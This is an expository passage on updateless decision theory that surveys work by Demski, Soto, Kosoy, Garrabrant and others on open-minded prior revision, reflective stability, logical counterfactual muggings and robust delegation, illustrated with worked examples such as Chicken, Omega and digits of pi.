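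Before he and his colleagues had proved their theorems, Demski expected something similar. He thought that an agent with a broad prior would "probably self-modify out of ignorance". One of his reasons is that if he can see UDT's problem with learning, a rational agent can see it too. This reason is less convincing, because an updateless agent that noticed the problem would still evaluate any remedy by its original prior, and by that prior the agent is right to care about the lizards. To want a remedy, it would have to doubt that its prior was the right one to use, and UDT as defined so far doesn't allow for that doubt.

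It is an open problem whether a prior can be rich enough for an agent to learn what situation it is in while UDT with that prior still satisfies Learning-UDT. Demski thinks Diffractor has made at least some progress on it. Such a prior would have to limit the influence of worlds that reward the agent for what it does elsewhere. For the agent to be stable, the prior would also have to limit the influence of worlds that reward the agent for changing how it decides.

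## Revising the prior, and whether revision can be stable

Open-minded updatelessness is an attempt to let an updateless agent act on doubts about its own prior. Macé, Clifton and Kollin proposed it in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) for agents that discover possibilities they hadn't considered, and Demski later defended a broader version. An open-minded agent still doesn't update on ordinary observations, but it can replace its prior and then follow the policy that looks best under the new one.

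### Possibilities the agent had not thought of

Being unaware of a possibility is different from being uncertain about it. Someone playing a board game may be unsure which card comes next, but may also not learn that a rule exists until halfway through the game. Ordinary updating can't deal with unawareness. If an agent has only considered X and Y and is certain that one of them is true, it has left no probability for a third possibility, Z, and updating will never raise Z above zero. The agent has to write a new prior that includes Z.

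Macé and colleagues call an agent closed-minded if it ignores such discoveries and keeps to its plan. This is dynamically consistent, but the plan may fail if, for example, the newly discovered rule forbids the next move. An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have had at the start, given everything it can now conceive of. It then follows the policy that is best by this new prior among those that agree with what it has already done.

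Their example is a game of Chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or dare. One driver, the predictor, moves first but knows how the other, our agent, would respond to either move. The agent gets 0 if it dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if it swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if both dare and they crash. A normal predictor swerves if it foresees that the agent will dare regardless, so the agent's best policy is to always dare.

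Some predictors may also be crazy, which means they dare no matter what they foresee. If the agent's prior gives probability *c* to a crazy predictor, always daring is worth −10*c*. A policy of swerving when the predictor dares is worth −1, because both kinds of predictor will then dare, so the agent should be willing to swerve if *c* is above 1/10.

Now suppose the agent has never thought of crazy predictors. It plans to always dare and expects the predictor to swerve, but the predictor dares. A closed-minded agent carries on and crashes. An open-minded agent realizes that the predictor might be crazy and asks what probability it should have given this before the game. If it thinks probability should be spread evenly over the kinds of predictor it knows about, its answer is 1/2. Daring is then worth −5 and swerving −1, so it swerves.

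The agent still hasn't updated on the predictor's move. If it had decided that the right prior probability was 1/20, daring would be worth −0.5 and it would keep daring, even though it can see that a crash will follow. An updateful agent would swerve whatever the prior.

The procedure doesn't specify how to choose the new prior. One popular idea, reverse Bayesianism, is to keep the ratios between the probabilities of old possibilities the same, so that an agent that thought X twice as likely as Y still thinks so after making room for Z. Macé and colleagues point to critics, including Mahtani as well as Steele and Stefánsson, who argue that this can't be a general rule because discovering Z may change how likely X is relative to Y.

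An agent might also change its mind about how to set priors. The driver that split its probability evenly might decide that it should have considered what evolutionary processes produce drivers, and lower its estimate from 1/2 to 1/20. If it did so before it had to move, it would go back to daring, even though it had discovered no new evidence or possibility. Macé and colleagues want their framework to allow such changes but leave the details for future work.

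### Exploiting an open mind

A normal predictor can exploit the open-minded driver. If it foresees that the driver will swerve on realizing that crazy predictors exist, it dares in order to bring about that realization. The driver gets −1 instead of the 0 it would have got by being stubborn.

Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't in general both avoid this kind of exploitation and follow the best policy under its revised prior. They describe a variant that revises its policy only when the revision wouldn't make it exploitable. In the example, this variant always dares, which is worth −5 under the revised prior that gives crazy predictors a probability of 1/2. They prefer the original version, which is worth −1 and is sometimes exploited.

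In the comments on *Open-minded updatelessness*, Daniel Kokotajlo objected that agents could act crazy so that others would add this possibility to their priors and give way. The authors replied that a driver who had known about crazy predictors from the start would also have chosen to swerve, and normal predictors would have exploited it in the same way. This reply works only if the driver's new prior is unaffected by what prompted the revision. If the right prior probability of a crazy predictor is 1/20, but seeing a predictor dare leads the driver to settle on 1/2, the driver has updated on its observation. A predictor can then exploit it in a case where a fully aware driver would have kept daring.

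An open-minded agent may also want to become closed-minded. Macé and colleagues think this happens only if revising takes more computation, the agent expects that staying open-minded could give it beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse, or others respond differently to open-minded agents. For example, others may find a closed-minded policy easier to predict, which would make it a more effective commitment.

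Before the game, the driver believes that every predictor is normal. If it learns that the predictor may try to change its mind, it expects 0 from locking in its policy and −1 from staying open, so it would lock in its policy and then crash if the predictor was crazy. To prefer staying open, it must give some probability to being wrong in a way it can't yet describe. The authors agreed with a commenter that an agent should do this and that it could prevent some bad commitments, but they said it doesn't settle what the agent should do once it understands the specific possibility.

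### Not knowing which prior to endorse

Demski gives a different reason for revising a prior. An agent may not know which prior it endorses. He imagines that people have discovered the correct human utility function, can build a working UDT agent, and need only choose its prior. His imaginary opponent says they should give it their own prior. With a broader prior, the agent would sacrifice utility to worlds that people don't believe in. With a prior that already took too many facts into account, it would refuse trades that people would approve of, such as Omega's.

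But people don't know exactly what their own prior is, so the AI would have to study them to find out. Suppose people have narrowed it down to two candidates, *P*₁ and *P*₂, and the AI will be able to tell which is right. *P*₂ is so bad by the standards of *P*₁ that even an updateless agent that gave each a 50% chance would cause a catastrophe. The opponent agrees that the AI should find out which is right and update on the answer. Demski replies that people are also still working out which prior to endorse, so they shouldn't be completely updateless either.

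For example, suppose the AI can start a machine. Starting it is worth −100 according to *P*₁ and 200 according to *P*₂, and leaving it off is worth 0. If the AI averages the two priors and ignores what it learns about people, starting the machine is worth 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 200 = 50, so the AI starts it. If the AI instead starts the machine only when *P*₂ turns out to be right, the expected value is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 200 = 100.

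An ordinary UDT agent can make this comparison too, and would choose the second policy, so the advantage of finding out over compromising is not yet a reason to abandon UDT. Demski's argument also needs the "nosy neighbours" that made the AI keep producing rainbows when puppies were what mattered. Suppose each candidate prior also applies, with equal weight, to what the AI does in the branch where people endorse the other prior. Always starting the machine is now worth 0.5 × (−200) + 0.5 × 400 = 100, while starting it only when *P*₂ is right is worth 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 200 = 50. The two values have swapped, so UDT always starts the machine, even after learning that people endorse *P*₁.

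Demski doesn't think the right prior is simply the most accurate one. The most accurate prior would be certain of the result of Omega's coin flip in advance, and an agent that used it would refuse to pay after heads. When theorists call the coin fair, they mean that the agent ought to treat both results as equally likely, even though only one will happen. An open-minded agent therefore needs to distinguish a mistake in its prior, which it should correct, from bad luck, which it should ignore. Demski doesn't provide a general test for telling them apart.

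### The earlier self's reason to prevent revision

Demski's opponent objects that any revision of the prior is a form of updating, so the agent has a reason to prevent it, as it had with Eventual Learning.

Demski answered in 2024 that he knew of no tiling theorem for UDT, so it was only a conjecture that a fully updateless agent would be any more stable. This reply is weaker now that he has published the 2025 theorems with Hsia and Rapoport. However, those theorems are for a single fixed prior, and there appears to be no equivalent for agents that revise their priors. The objection also doesn't depend on whether UDT is stable, because an agent that expects to revise its prior can foresee a loss, as judged by its current prior, either way.

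The opponent also argues that an agent has no choice but to trust its own prior. He cites work by the philosopher Ben Levinstein, which shows that an agent comparing possible beliefs by the decisions they would lead to will rate its own beliefs highest. Demski says this applies only to alternatives that the agent can write down in full. Alice can think Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers without knowing what they are. If *P_A* and *P_B* are their probabilities, her trust in him takes the form

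$$P_A\left(X \mid P_B(X) = y\right) = y$$

Alice thinks there is a 30% chance of rain, but she defers to Bob's forecasts. If she learns that he thinks it is 80%, she will say 80% too. An agent can trust its own future beliefs in the same way.

The opponent replies that Alice can treat Bob's beliefs as evidence without changing her prior. Demski answers that to do this, she must already have considered all the ways his beliefs might turn out, and they may be too large and complicated to fit inside hers. The opponent concludes that revising a prior is just a shortcut for agents with limited computing power, and that UDT is still the ideal. Demski introduces *P*₁ and *P*₂ to resist this conclusion.

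An agent can also trust its future self's beliefs without wanting it to act on them. Before Omega flips the coin, the agent completely trusts its later belief about the result, because it will have seen how the coin landed. It still wants its later self to pay after heads, as if it didn't know the result. The earlier self will welcome a revision only if it thinks the later prior will be better for choosing policies, which accuracy alone doesn't guarantee.

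Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on updatelessness, doubted that an agent can update on which prior it endorses any more safely than it can update on anything else. Which prior an agent ends up endorsing is another fact about the world, and someone could make the agent's payoff depend on that fact.

For example, suppose an agent thinks it is equally likely to end up endorsing *P*₁ or *P*₂. Omega will ask it for $10 in the first case, and in the second will give it $100 if it would have paid in the first. Before the agent reflects, being willing to pay has an expected value of $45. But if it then settles on *P*₁ and updates on having done so, it sees no benefit in paying. Before reflecting, it would have wanted to prevent this update, just as an updateful agent wants to bind itself before a coin flip.

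Demski was willing to assume that such cases don't arise to get clean results, as long as the theory handled them "somewhat sanely". This would be another fairness assumption, excluding environments that punish an agent for correcting its prior, whereas the earlier ones exclude environments that reward an agent for changing how it decides.

### Bargaining over the prior

Demski uses a bargaining model to suggest how an agent might revise its prior without fully updating. In the example of Omega's five visits, the best bargain is to pay twice. Demski notes that a fair coin may no longer have 50-50 weights after such a bargain.

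If the lucky branch has weight *w*, each payment gains $10,000 × *w* and costs $100 × (1 − *w*). An agent that values every dollar equally pays all five times if *w* is above 1/101 and never pays if it is below. Paying twice is as good as any other option only if *w* is exactly 1/101, so the bargain amounts to treating the lucky result of a fair coin as having a probability of about 1%. Under the original prior, the three refusals give up 3 × $4,950 = $14,850, so an agent that still used that prior would have a strong reason to get out of the bargain.

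Demski developed the idea further in *Geometric UDT* (2025). The hypotheses in the agent's prior bargain over its policy, and if they can't agree, the agent does what an updateful agent would do. Writing π_d for this default policy and *H_i* for the hypotheses, the agent chooses

$$\pi^* = \underset{\pi}{\operatorname{argmax}} \prod_i \Big( \mathbb{E}(u \mid \pi, H_i) - \mathbb{E}(u \mid \pi_d, H_i) \Big)$$

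Each factor is the amount that one hypothesis gains compared with the default.

In the nosy version of puppies and rainbows, the default is to make whatever matters in each world. This is worth 100 if rainbows matter and 90 if puppies do. Making more of one means making less of the other, so no bargain benefits both hypotheses, and the agent keeps to the default. It makes puppies if it observes that puppies matter, whereas a UDT agent would make rainbows everywhere.

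A commenter noticed that the formula can go wrong when a policy does worse than the default under both hypotheses, because two negative numbers have a positive product. In this example, making nothing would lose 100 under one hypothesis and 90 under the other compared with the default, for a product of 9,000, while the default scores zero. The rule therefore has to exclude policies that do worse than the default under any hypothesis.

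*Geometric UDT* distinguishes between the "honest" prior the agent starts with and the "fair" prior the bargain implies. If no hypothesis can gain without another losing, the policy maximizes expected utility under some prior, so the agent still counts as a UDT agent. In this example, the fair prior gives rainbows a probability of 9/19, or about 47%, instead of 50%. Under that prior, making puppies everywhere, making rainbows everywhere and making what matters in each world are equally good.

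Whether such an agent is stable depends on which prior it uses to evaluate changes to itself. Under the fair prior, it has no reason to abandon the bargain, and the theorem for UDT 1.1 applies if Policy Fairness holds. Under the honest prior, the default is worth 95 and making rainbows everywhere is worth 100, so it would gain 5 by rewriting itself as an ordinary UDT agent. To be stable, it therefore has to use the fair prior for all its decisions, including those about its own code.

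One commenter thought that making rainbows everywhere was the right answer, because rainbows are easier to make and the agent has no reason to find out which world it is in if that makes no difference to value under either hypothesis. Demski agrees if the 50-50 split represents what people actually want. If it represents uncertainty about their true values, he prefers a policy that is guaranteed to do reasonably well by those values, whatever they are. The guarantee is only that the agent will do at least as well as an updateful one. If people value rainbows, ordinary UDT produces 200 and the bargain 100, while if they value puppies, it produces 0 and the bargain 90. The bargain therefore insures against the case where people value puppies, but has a lower expected value than ordinary UDT under the honest prior.

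Demski acknowledges that the proposal works badly when some hypotheses are opposites, so that any gain under one is a loss under another. The product can then never be above zero, and the agent has no reason to depart from the default. With a very broad prior, every hypothesis may have an opposite, so an agent that followed the default would be updateful and have the usual incentive to rewrite itself. Demski suggests that it may be enough for the policy to satisfy a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen so that it very probably includes the correct one.

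### Being updateless about some things

Soto argued in 2024 that no theory can have the full benefits of both learning and not updating. Updating on a fact lets an agent adapt to its situation, while not updating lets it cooperate with versions of itself that would have observed something else. An agent can't avoid this trade-off by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use. If that decision depends on what it has learned, it has already updated. If it doesn't, the agent is updateless and may ignore something it needed.

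Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information. In his view, learning simply means responding to new information in the way one's past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but pointed out that the past self has to use its prior to decide which facts should affect the agent's later actions, and a poor prior will lead it to choose badly.

Soto describes many partly updateless theories between the fully updateful and fully updateless ones. Each corresponds to a set of facts that the agent commits not to update on. With three facts there are eight such sets, from the empty set, which makes the agent fully updateful, to the set of all three, which makes it fully updateless.

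These theories can't all be ranked from less to more updateless. For example, one agent might update on everything except the result of Omega's coin, and another on everything except whether it is on Earth or in Lizard World. The first pays Omega and soon stops caring about lizards, while the second refuses to pay Omega and keeps trying to please the lizards.

Soto thinks only complete updatelessness guarantees stability, and that real agents are unlikely to be completely updateless. He expects them to behave more as if a small part that learns slowly sets policies for a larger part that learns quickly. The small part might recommend paying Omega, and the agent would pay for a long time, but the small part might eventually stop recommending it. This resembles Eventual Learning and is unstable for the same reason. Soto believes any problems this approach leaves unsolved can't be solved even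 in principle.

He considers open-minded updatelessness another partial commitment that doesn't escape the trade-off. A defender of the theory replied that if an agent knows of a specific way that staying open-minded could harm it, and thinks this likely enough, open-minded updatelessness may itself recommend that the agent stop revising. If the agent knows of no such danger, the defender argued, it would be arbitrary to assume one. This is a reasonable defence of open-mindedness as a way to choose, but it doesn't make the theory reflectively stable, because on this account an agent may sometimes have good reason to replace it.

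Demski told Soto that an agent can pay in some muggings and refuse in others, and that it can also divide a single mugging by choosing at random whether to pay. If Omega pays out in proportion to the agent's probability of paying, a 50% chance of paying is worth $22.50 before the flip and costs $5 on average after heads. Each amount is half what it would be if the agent were certain to pay. The agent can therefore decide how much to sacrifice, but whatever it sacrifices still benefits only the other branch. Demski saw no conflict between this and Soto's claim about individual decisions.

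Soto and Demski disagreed more about what to study next. Because there is no general solution, Soto would rather study which updates are likely to be safe for the particular priors and environments that people have. Demski still wants a general theory. He expects it to need simplifying assumptions, but thinks its main conclusions will often hold as the assumptions become more realistic.

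## Being updateless about mathematical facts

Finishing a calculation can change an agent's probabilities even if the agent has no new evidence and hasn't reconsidered its prior. The theorems about updateless agents don't cover this case. They assume that policies are ranked by a single distribution *p*, as if the agent had already worked out everything that follows from what it knows.

### A digit of pi instead of a coin

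Suppose Omega replaces the coin with the millionth digit of pi. If the digit is even, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it is odd, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid had the digit been even. When the agent hears the rules, it can't yet compute the digit, so it gives each parity a probability of 1/2. By the time Omega asks for money, the agent will have had time to compute the digit.

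*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* shows how this brings back the incentive to self-modify. Suppose the agent writes a successor to play in its place and keeps the winnings. The successor will be able to compute the digit, but the agent has to write the successor before it knows the digit. The agent only has to decide whether the successor pays when asked. Choosing a successor that pays is equivalent to accepting a bet that wins $100 if the digit is odd and loses $10 if it is even. An agent willing to bet on digits of pi values this bet at $45, as it would for a coin flip, so it writes a successor that will pay even when it has a proof that the digit is even.

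Now suppose the agent plays the game itself. Let *p*₀ be its probabilities when it hears the rules, and *p*₁ its probabilities once it has computed the digit and found it to be even. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_0}(u \mid \text{pay}) = \$45 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}_{p_1}(u \mid \text{pay}) = -\$10$$

Refusing is worth $0 under either distribution. An agent that uses the result of its calculation therefore refuses, and because Omega can predict this, it wins nothing if the digit is odd. When it first hears the rules, it can foresee this and should be willing to spend up to $45 on an edit that makes it pay. It has this incentive even if it never updates on an observation. The theorem for UDT 1.1 doesn't apply here, because it assumes the agent judges policies by the same *p* throughout.

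*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* concludes that a stable agent seems to need an unchanging "logical prior" over mathematical statements. Such an agent would have to keep paying even when the parity of the digit was as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4, to benefit copies of itself in worlds it knows to be impossible.

The argument grew out of a bargaining problem of Dai's. One agent wants only paperclips and another wants only staples, and a digit of pi determines which of them controls the universe. The winner can make 10¹⁰ of its own item or let the loser have 10²⁰ of the loser's item. Before either agent has computed the digit, a deal in which the winner chooses the second option offers each a 50% chance of 10²⁰ of its own item instead of a 50% chance of 10¹⁰. Once they know the digit, the loser has nothing to offer, and a winner that uses this knowledge makes 10¹⁰ of its own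 item.

### Why hiding the digit does not help

UDT deals with an ordinary coin by making the result an input to the policy and ranking policies without conditioning on that result. Doing the same with the digit takes more than making sure nobody tells the agent what it is, because the agent might calculate it.

But the agent has to work out what each policy is worth. Its model of the world includes the program that Omega uses to find the digit, and if the agent runs this program while comparing policies, it learns the parity. An agent with enough computing power would therefore find, before receiving any input, that paying is worth −$10, though it could never learn the result of a coin flip this way.

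A commenter under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* uses possible worlds to explain how observations differ from calculations. A UDT agent learns from an observation where it is within a fixed collection of worlds. It can learn from a calculation what happens in those worlds, or even which worlds belong in the collection, and this changes the value of the whole strategy. The commenter thought this broke UDT's assumptions and that the right answer here seemed to be not to pay.

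To pay, the agent would have to be *logically updateless*, which means choosing its policy without using the results of computations that the policy is meant to respond to. It would use *p*₀ to choose both what to do if it computes that the digit is even and what to do if it computes that the digit is odd. Before choosing, it must think enough to understand Omega's rules and the consequences of its policies, but not so much that it finds the digit. Most proposed algorithms for this choose a policy after a short period of thought and then stick to it.

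### What an impossible world could be

Omega also faces a difficulty when the digit is odd, because it has to decide whether the agent would have paid if the digit had been even and the agent had checked it. But an agent that checks correctly finds that the digit is odd. In standard logic, anything follows from a false premise, so "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses" are both true. A commenter concluded that the problem was not well defined, and another participant replied that stating it now looked about as hard as solving it.

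Omega could tell the agent that the digit is even and see what it does. The result is well defined, because Omega only has to run the agent's program on a given input. But this test works only for agents that take Omega's word for it, and the agent in the example does its own calculation.

If the agent checks the parity of the digit, Omega could run an edited copy of the agent's program that replaces the result with "even" wherever the program computes it. This edit is easy if the calculation happens in one place and harder if it is spread through the program. It is harder still if the false statement is that 1 is an even number, since so much else depends on it. There may be no single correct way to make the edit, in which case the result depends on the details of Omega's program. An agent that knew those details would want to write its code so that Omega's procedure classified it as one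 that pays. If we count problems like this, no decision theory is reflectively stable, so a stability theorem would need a fairness premise that excludes them.

Another approach compares the lengths of proofs. Suppose any proof that the digit is odd is very long, but there is a short proof that the agent pays if the digit is even. Omega then treats the agent as one that would pay. There can't also be a short proof that the agent doesn't pay if the digit is even, because the two together would make a short proof that the digit is odd. One objection is that a digit's parity might happen to have a short proof, and it seems wrong to penalize the agent for this. One reply is that a mathematical fact may only work as a coin if it is harder to prove than simple facts about the agent. If the "coin" were the statement 1 = 1, the agent would have known the result from the start and would never have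 wanted to commit to paying.

One could also try to assign probabilities to impossible worlds directly. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, from a 2013 meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an attempt that gives every complete theory, even an inconsistent one, a quality between 0 and 1. The quality is the probability that the theory satisfies a randomly chosen consistency constraint, such as containing "A and B" whenever it contains A and B separately. Consistent theories have quality 1, and a statement has the quality of the highest-quality theory that includes it. This ranks impossible worlds by how inconsistent they are, but the attempt has problems when Omega needs to know what the agent would do if a digit of pi were different.

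*the many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging* suggests asking why Omega used this particular number. Suppose Omega picked a random position in pi. The other branch is then a consistent world in which it picked a different position and found an odd digit. If half of the possible positions have even digits, paying is worth the usual $45. But if Omega looks for even digits and finds one 95% of the time, paying is worth 0.05 × $100 − 0.95 × $10 = −$4.50, so the agent should refuse. This makes the problem much more like the one with a physical coin. However, this approach doesn't cover the case where Omega could only ever have used the millionth digit, which is the case where an agent would have to care about an impossible world.

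### A model with proofs of different lengths

A commenter under Demski's post *Two Types of Updatelessness* built a small model of the game using proof lengths. The agent can search only short proofs, while Omega can also search medium ones, which are long enough to simulate the agent completely. Determining the digit's parity takes a long proof. If the digit is odd, Omega pays out when it finds a medium proof that "if the digit is even, the agent pays".

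The agent looks for short proofs of what each action would lead to if the digit were even and if it were odd. It then takes the action with the highest total over the two cases. With payments of $10 and $100, it can prove that paying leads to −$10 in one case and $100 in the other, for a total of $90. Refusing could do better only if Omega paid out anyway, for a total of $100. Omega would then need a medium proof that the agent pays if the digit is even. But if the agent refuses, there is a medium proof that it refuses, and the two proofs together show that the digit is odd. This contradicts the assumption that finding the parity takes a long proof, so the agent pays.

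The commenter saw a serious flaw in this result. The agent doesn't know that the digit is hard to compute and can't prove it with short proofs. As far as it can tell, there might be a medium-length proof that the digit is odd, in which case Omega could prove anything about what happens if the digit is even and would reward every agent. So the agent pays only because it can't work out what refusing would lead to.

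Demski replied that an agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs could judge from experience that a digit is hard to compute. The commenter accepted that this might work. The agent could then spend a small, fixed amount of time choosing a successor and let the successor play. Such an agent would pay in the logical mugging, but it would still choose a successor that computes the digit if the task were only to bet on it. But Demski pointed out that the agent's early beliefs could be bad enough that it would choose a terrible policy.

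### Who gains from not updating

In the post, Demski calls updateless reasoning *all-upside* when it benefits the agent in its actual situation, and *mixed-upside* when it benefits only other possible versions of the agent.

His all-upside example is Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. As in the original problem, box B is full only if the predictor expects the agent to leave box A behind. The agent can simulate the predictor and find out what it predicted. If the agent uses this result, it will take both boxes whatever the prediction was. The predictor can work this out without simulating the agent in detail, so it leaves B empty and the agent gets $1,000. If the agent instead commits to taking only B without using the simulation, the predictor can foresee this too, so it fills B and the agent gets $1,000,000.

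Counterfactual mugging is his mixed-upside example. An agent that pays loses $10, and the benefit goes to a version of itself that it no longer believes exists. Whether this is a good trade depends on the prior.

A commenter objected that different possible selves gain in both problems. In Agent Simulates Predictor, an agent that sees an empty box B and still leaves A behind makes its own situation impossible, whereas an agent that pays Omega still exists, with $10 less. Demski agreed and restated the distinction as one between all-upside choices, which rule out possible worlds in a way that is definitely an improvement, and mixed-upside choices, which are a gamble. He thinks an agent can be much more confident in a choice that is good however the probabilities shift, because it is unclear what the agent's real prior over mathematical facts is.

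In a variant of the logical mugging, Omega asks for $10 whatever the parity of the digit, and pays $100 if the agent would also have paid after finding the opposite parity. An agent that always pays is certain to gain $90, and one that never pays gets nothing. Omega still has to consider an impossible world, but the agent no longer needs to assign that world a probability.

Demski suspects that mixed-upside reasoning "falls apart" when the uncertainty is mathematical. The agent has to ignore enough mathematics to pay Omega but know enough to understand the problem, and it is not obvious which mathematics it should ignore. He asks what an agent should do if the mugging depends on whether a large number is prime, since it could use any number of rules of thumb about primes before deciding.

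Suppose Omega asks for $10 if a certain hundred-digit number is composite, and would have paid $100 if it were prime. Paying is worthwhile if the number has more than a 1/11 (about 9%) chance of being prime. An agent that knows nothing about primes might put the chance at 50% and pay. An agent that knows how rare primes of this size are would put it at about 0.4% and refuse. If that agent then finds that no prime below a million divides the number, the probability rises to about 11% and it should pay. If a full test then shows that the number is composite, the agent refuses. Each probability is reasonable at some stage of the calculation, and UDT doesn't specify which stage counts as the prior.

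An updateless agent facing a logical mugging needs a point at which to stop thinking about mathematics and choose its policy. The standard mugging doesn't raise this problem, because the agent has one natural state of ignorance about the coin. The stopping point also affects other decisions, since an agent that stops early enough to pay in a logical mugging may not know mathematics that it needs for everything else.

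### Whether stability should extend to logic

A commenter on Demski's post argued that an agent must be stable here too. Under ordinary expected utility maximization, the commenter said, an agent that can turn itself today into one that will pay tomorrow should do so. Studying theories that are not reflectively stable would then be a waste of time, because an AI would not keep them for long. Demski replied that stability and logical uncertainty may be incompatible. The right theory might be stable without being fully updateless in mixed-upside cases, or we might have to give up stability and find another way to get its benefits.

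He also suggested that an agent counts as unstable if it regrets decisions that result from foreseeable changes in its beliefs during normal operation. Wanting to edit itself does not always indicate instability, since an agent may have good reason to do so if Omega threatens it or plans to replace its prior. The logical mugging is a counterexample by this standard, because computing a digit is a normal operation.

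People also disagree about what a decision theory is for. A participant in the discussion of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* thought that logical priors were very likely the right answer to "What kind of AI should I write?", but noted that Dai was asking the harder question of which decision theory to follow oneself. Someone about to write a program can use their present uncertainty about the digit, but someone who already knows the digit would first have to explain why their earlier uncertainty should still matter.

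Vanessa Kosoy thinks an agent should keep to its prior about physics but learn about logic. One reason is that we generally can't guarantee that an agent will learn about the physical world. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example with two possible worlds. In the first, the agent goes to heaven forever if it makes a certain first move and to hell forever if it makes the other. In the second, the results are reversed. No policy does well in both, and the agent can't experiment because a wrong first move is permanent. Calculations are usually safer, since an agent can run them many times before it acts.

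Kosoy's framework builds on a theory that Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, developed for agents whose hypotheses cover both the results of computations and the state of the physical world. She has since renamed it Formal Computational Realism. The agent first runs simulations and other calculations, and then produces a program that will deal with the outside world. Her criterion concerns its *regret*, the amount by which it does worse than the best available policy. In outline, if *L*_Θ(π) is the expected loss from following policy π when the mathematical hypothesis Θ is true, the regret is

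$$\mathrm{Reg}_\Theta(\pi) = L_\Theta(\pi) - \min_{\pi'} L_\Theta(\pi')$$

The agent satisfies the criterion if, as its computing time grows, its regret tends to zero for every hypothesis in a given class. These hypotheses are about mathematics that a computer can work out. The agent still evaluates policies by its prior about the physical world, so it doesn't need to find out which physical world it is in.

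Kosoy says such an agent will not keep paying in a repeated logical mugging if Omega always uses the same digit, but will if Omega uses a new digit each time, for a suitable definition of "new". This is how Demski wanted an agent to behave when Omega returned every week. Kosoy accepts that her criterion departs from strict updatelessness, because it ignores the side effects of running computations. She defends this as a kind of fairness, since she thinks an agent should be judged by its decisions and not by the thinking that leads to them.

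Kosoy believes her criterion implies something like Eventual Learning. It leaves the agent with the same reason to edit itself, because before the agent learns a reused digit, it would rather force itself to keep paying. Her position seems better understood as an account of how an agent should learn than as a way to make an updateless agent stable.

In a discussion with Soto, someone proposed the simpler rule of updating on computations but not on observations. They accepted that an agent following it would lose some value in logical muggings, but thought it could sometimes make up for this with a commitment. Soto's main objections were that there may be no sharp line between mathematical and empirical information, and that an agent can't be sure others will also give up the advantages of being logically updateless, which might matter in bargaining even if nobody ever meets Omega. Another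 participant defended separating mathematical from empirical information, arguing that a mathematical question has only one possible answer, which unlimited computing power would reveal, while learning about the physical world would still require evidence.

Under the simpler rule, an agent's choice can depend on how it learns the digit. If it reads the digit from a calculator's display, that is an observation, so the agent doesn't update on it and pays Omega. If it does the same calculation in its head, it updates and refuses. Before the game, it would then prefer to leave the calculation to the calculator. To avoid this, the rule would have to depend on what the agent learns rather than how, which requires the kind of line that Soto doubts exists.

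### What either side has proved

Neither side has a theorem that settles the question. Demski and Soto worked on a logically updateless decision theory in 2023, but Demski and colleagues say the resulting version of UDT was not very good and did not lead to a tiling theorem. In late 2024, Demski mentioned in *Seeking Collaborators* that a colleague had a limited tiling result for agents that learn about mathematics by *logical induction*, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them over time. Demski thought this area had the clearest open problems and that new theorems would be easiest to find there.

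The 2025 theorems do not cover agents that are updateless about mathematical facts. Demski and colleagues describe two obstacles to extending them. First, an agent that has had little time to think can believe almost anything, so a policy based on its early beliefs will be more or less arbitrary. The second obstacle is getting the agent to act as if it had updated on its calculations whenever this is advantageous, as it does with the demonstration flips in their version of counterfactual mugging.

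The other obstacle is that calculation doesn't give an agent a clear list of observations. Many of its probabilities shift at once, and no single statement sums up what it has learned. Demski and colleagues therefore let a policy respond to the agent's entire state of belief. But a full description of that state is longer than any statement the agent currently assigns a probability to, so the agent can't yet say how likely it is to end up in any particular state. They describe a construction by Sam Eisenstat that deals with this, and conjecture, but have not proved, that a few further conditions would make a version of UDT 1.0 tile. One condition is that the expected value of a sum of two quantities should equal the sum of their expected values.

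The unreviewed note *Tiling Without Omniscience* claims that an agent that doesn't know all the consequences of its beliefs can recognize its own stability using only its own estimates. But the proof evaluates the agent's whole policy by its estimates at one stage of its thinking, and explicitly not by its later ones. The conflict in the logical mugging is between an early estimate of 1/2 and a later estimate of 0 or 1 for the same digit. The result therefore doesn't show that an agent that keeps revising its policy as it computes would choose not to modify itself.

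Kosoy has not proved the main claims about her criterion either. She leaves to future work a proof that it implies something like Eventual Learning, and the exact conditions under which an agent that satisfies it will come to behave like an updateless or FDT agent. According to MATS's *Abram Demski*, an undated profile from a research mentoring programme, Demski has given lower priority to combining UDT with learning. He now studies when one updateful agent should trust another, using one logical inductor to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another to represent progress in AI.

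## Agents with limited computing power

The usual examples of updateless decision theory involve agents with unlimited computing power. From the start, these agents know everything that follows from their beliefs, so they learn more only by observing. An agent with limited computing power also gets better at reasoning as it computes for longer. If it chooses its policy at the start, as an updateless agent should, it chooses when it is least able to tell a good policy from a bad one.

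### Handing control to a stronger program

Scott Garrabrant argues that this is why it is much harder to be updateless about mathematics than about observations. An agent that is updateless only about observations can choose a table that pairs each observation with an action. Its later selves look up what they observed and take the paired action. The agent understands the table completely, so it takes no risk by letting the table determine its later actions.

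A limited agent can't write such a table for everything it might later calculate, so it has to choose a program that will do mathematics the agent can't yet follow. Garrabrant calls this a problem of robust delegation, in which a limited agent has to get a more powerful one to do its bidding. People who direct a powerful AI face the same problem. Garrabrant thinks a reflectively stable agent needs a single centre of control throughout its existence. This centre must be simple enough for the weak early agent to follow, and the strong later agent must still use all its abilities on the centre's behalf.

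Garrabrant also argues that being logically updateless amounts to choosing a successor. A policy for calculations assigns an action to each possible result. A program can implement such a policy by calculating the result and then taking the assigned action. Conversely, any program can be treated as a policy of this kind, with its output as the "result" and a rule to do whatever that output prescribes. So an agent that picks a policy for its future calculations is picking the program it will later run, which is its successor. In the mugging with a digit of pi, the program that pays is both the updateless version of the early agent and the "son of" that agent.

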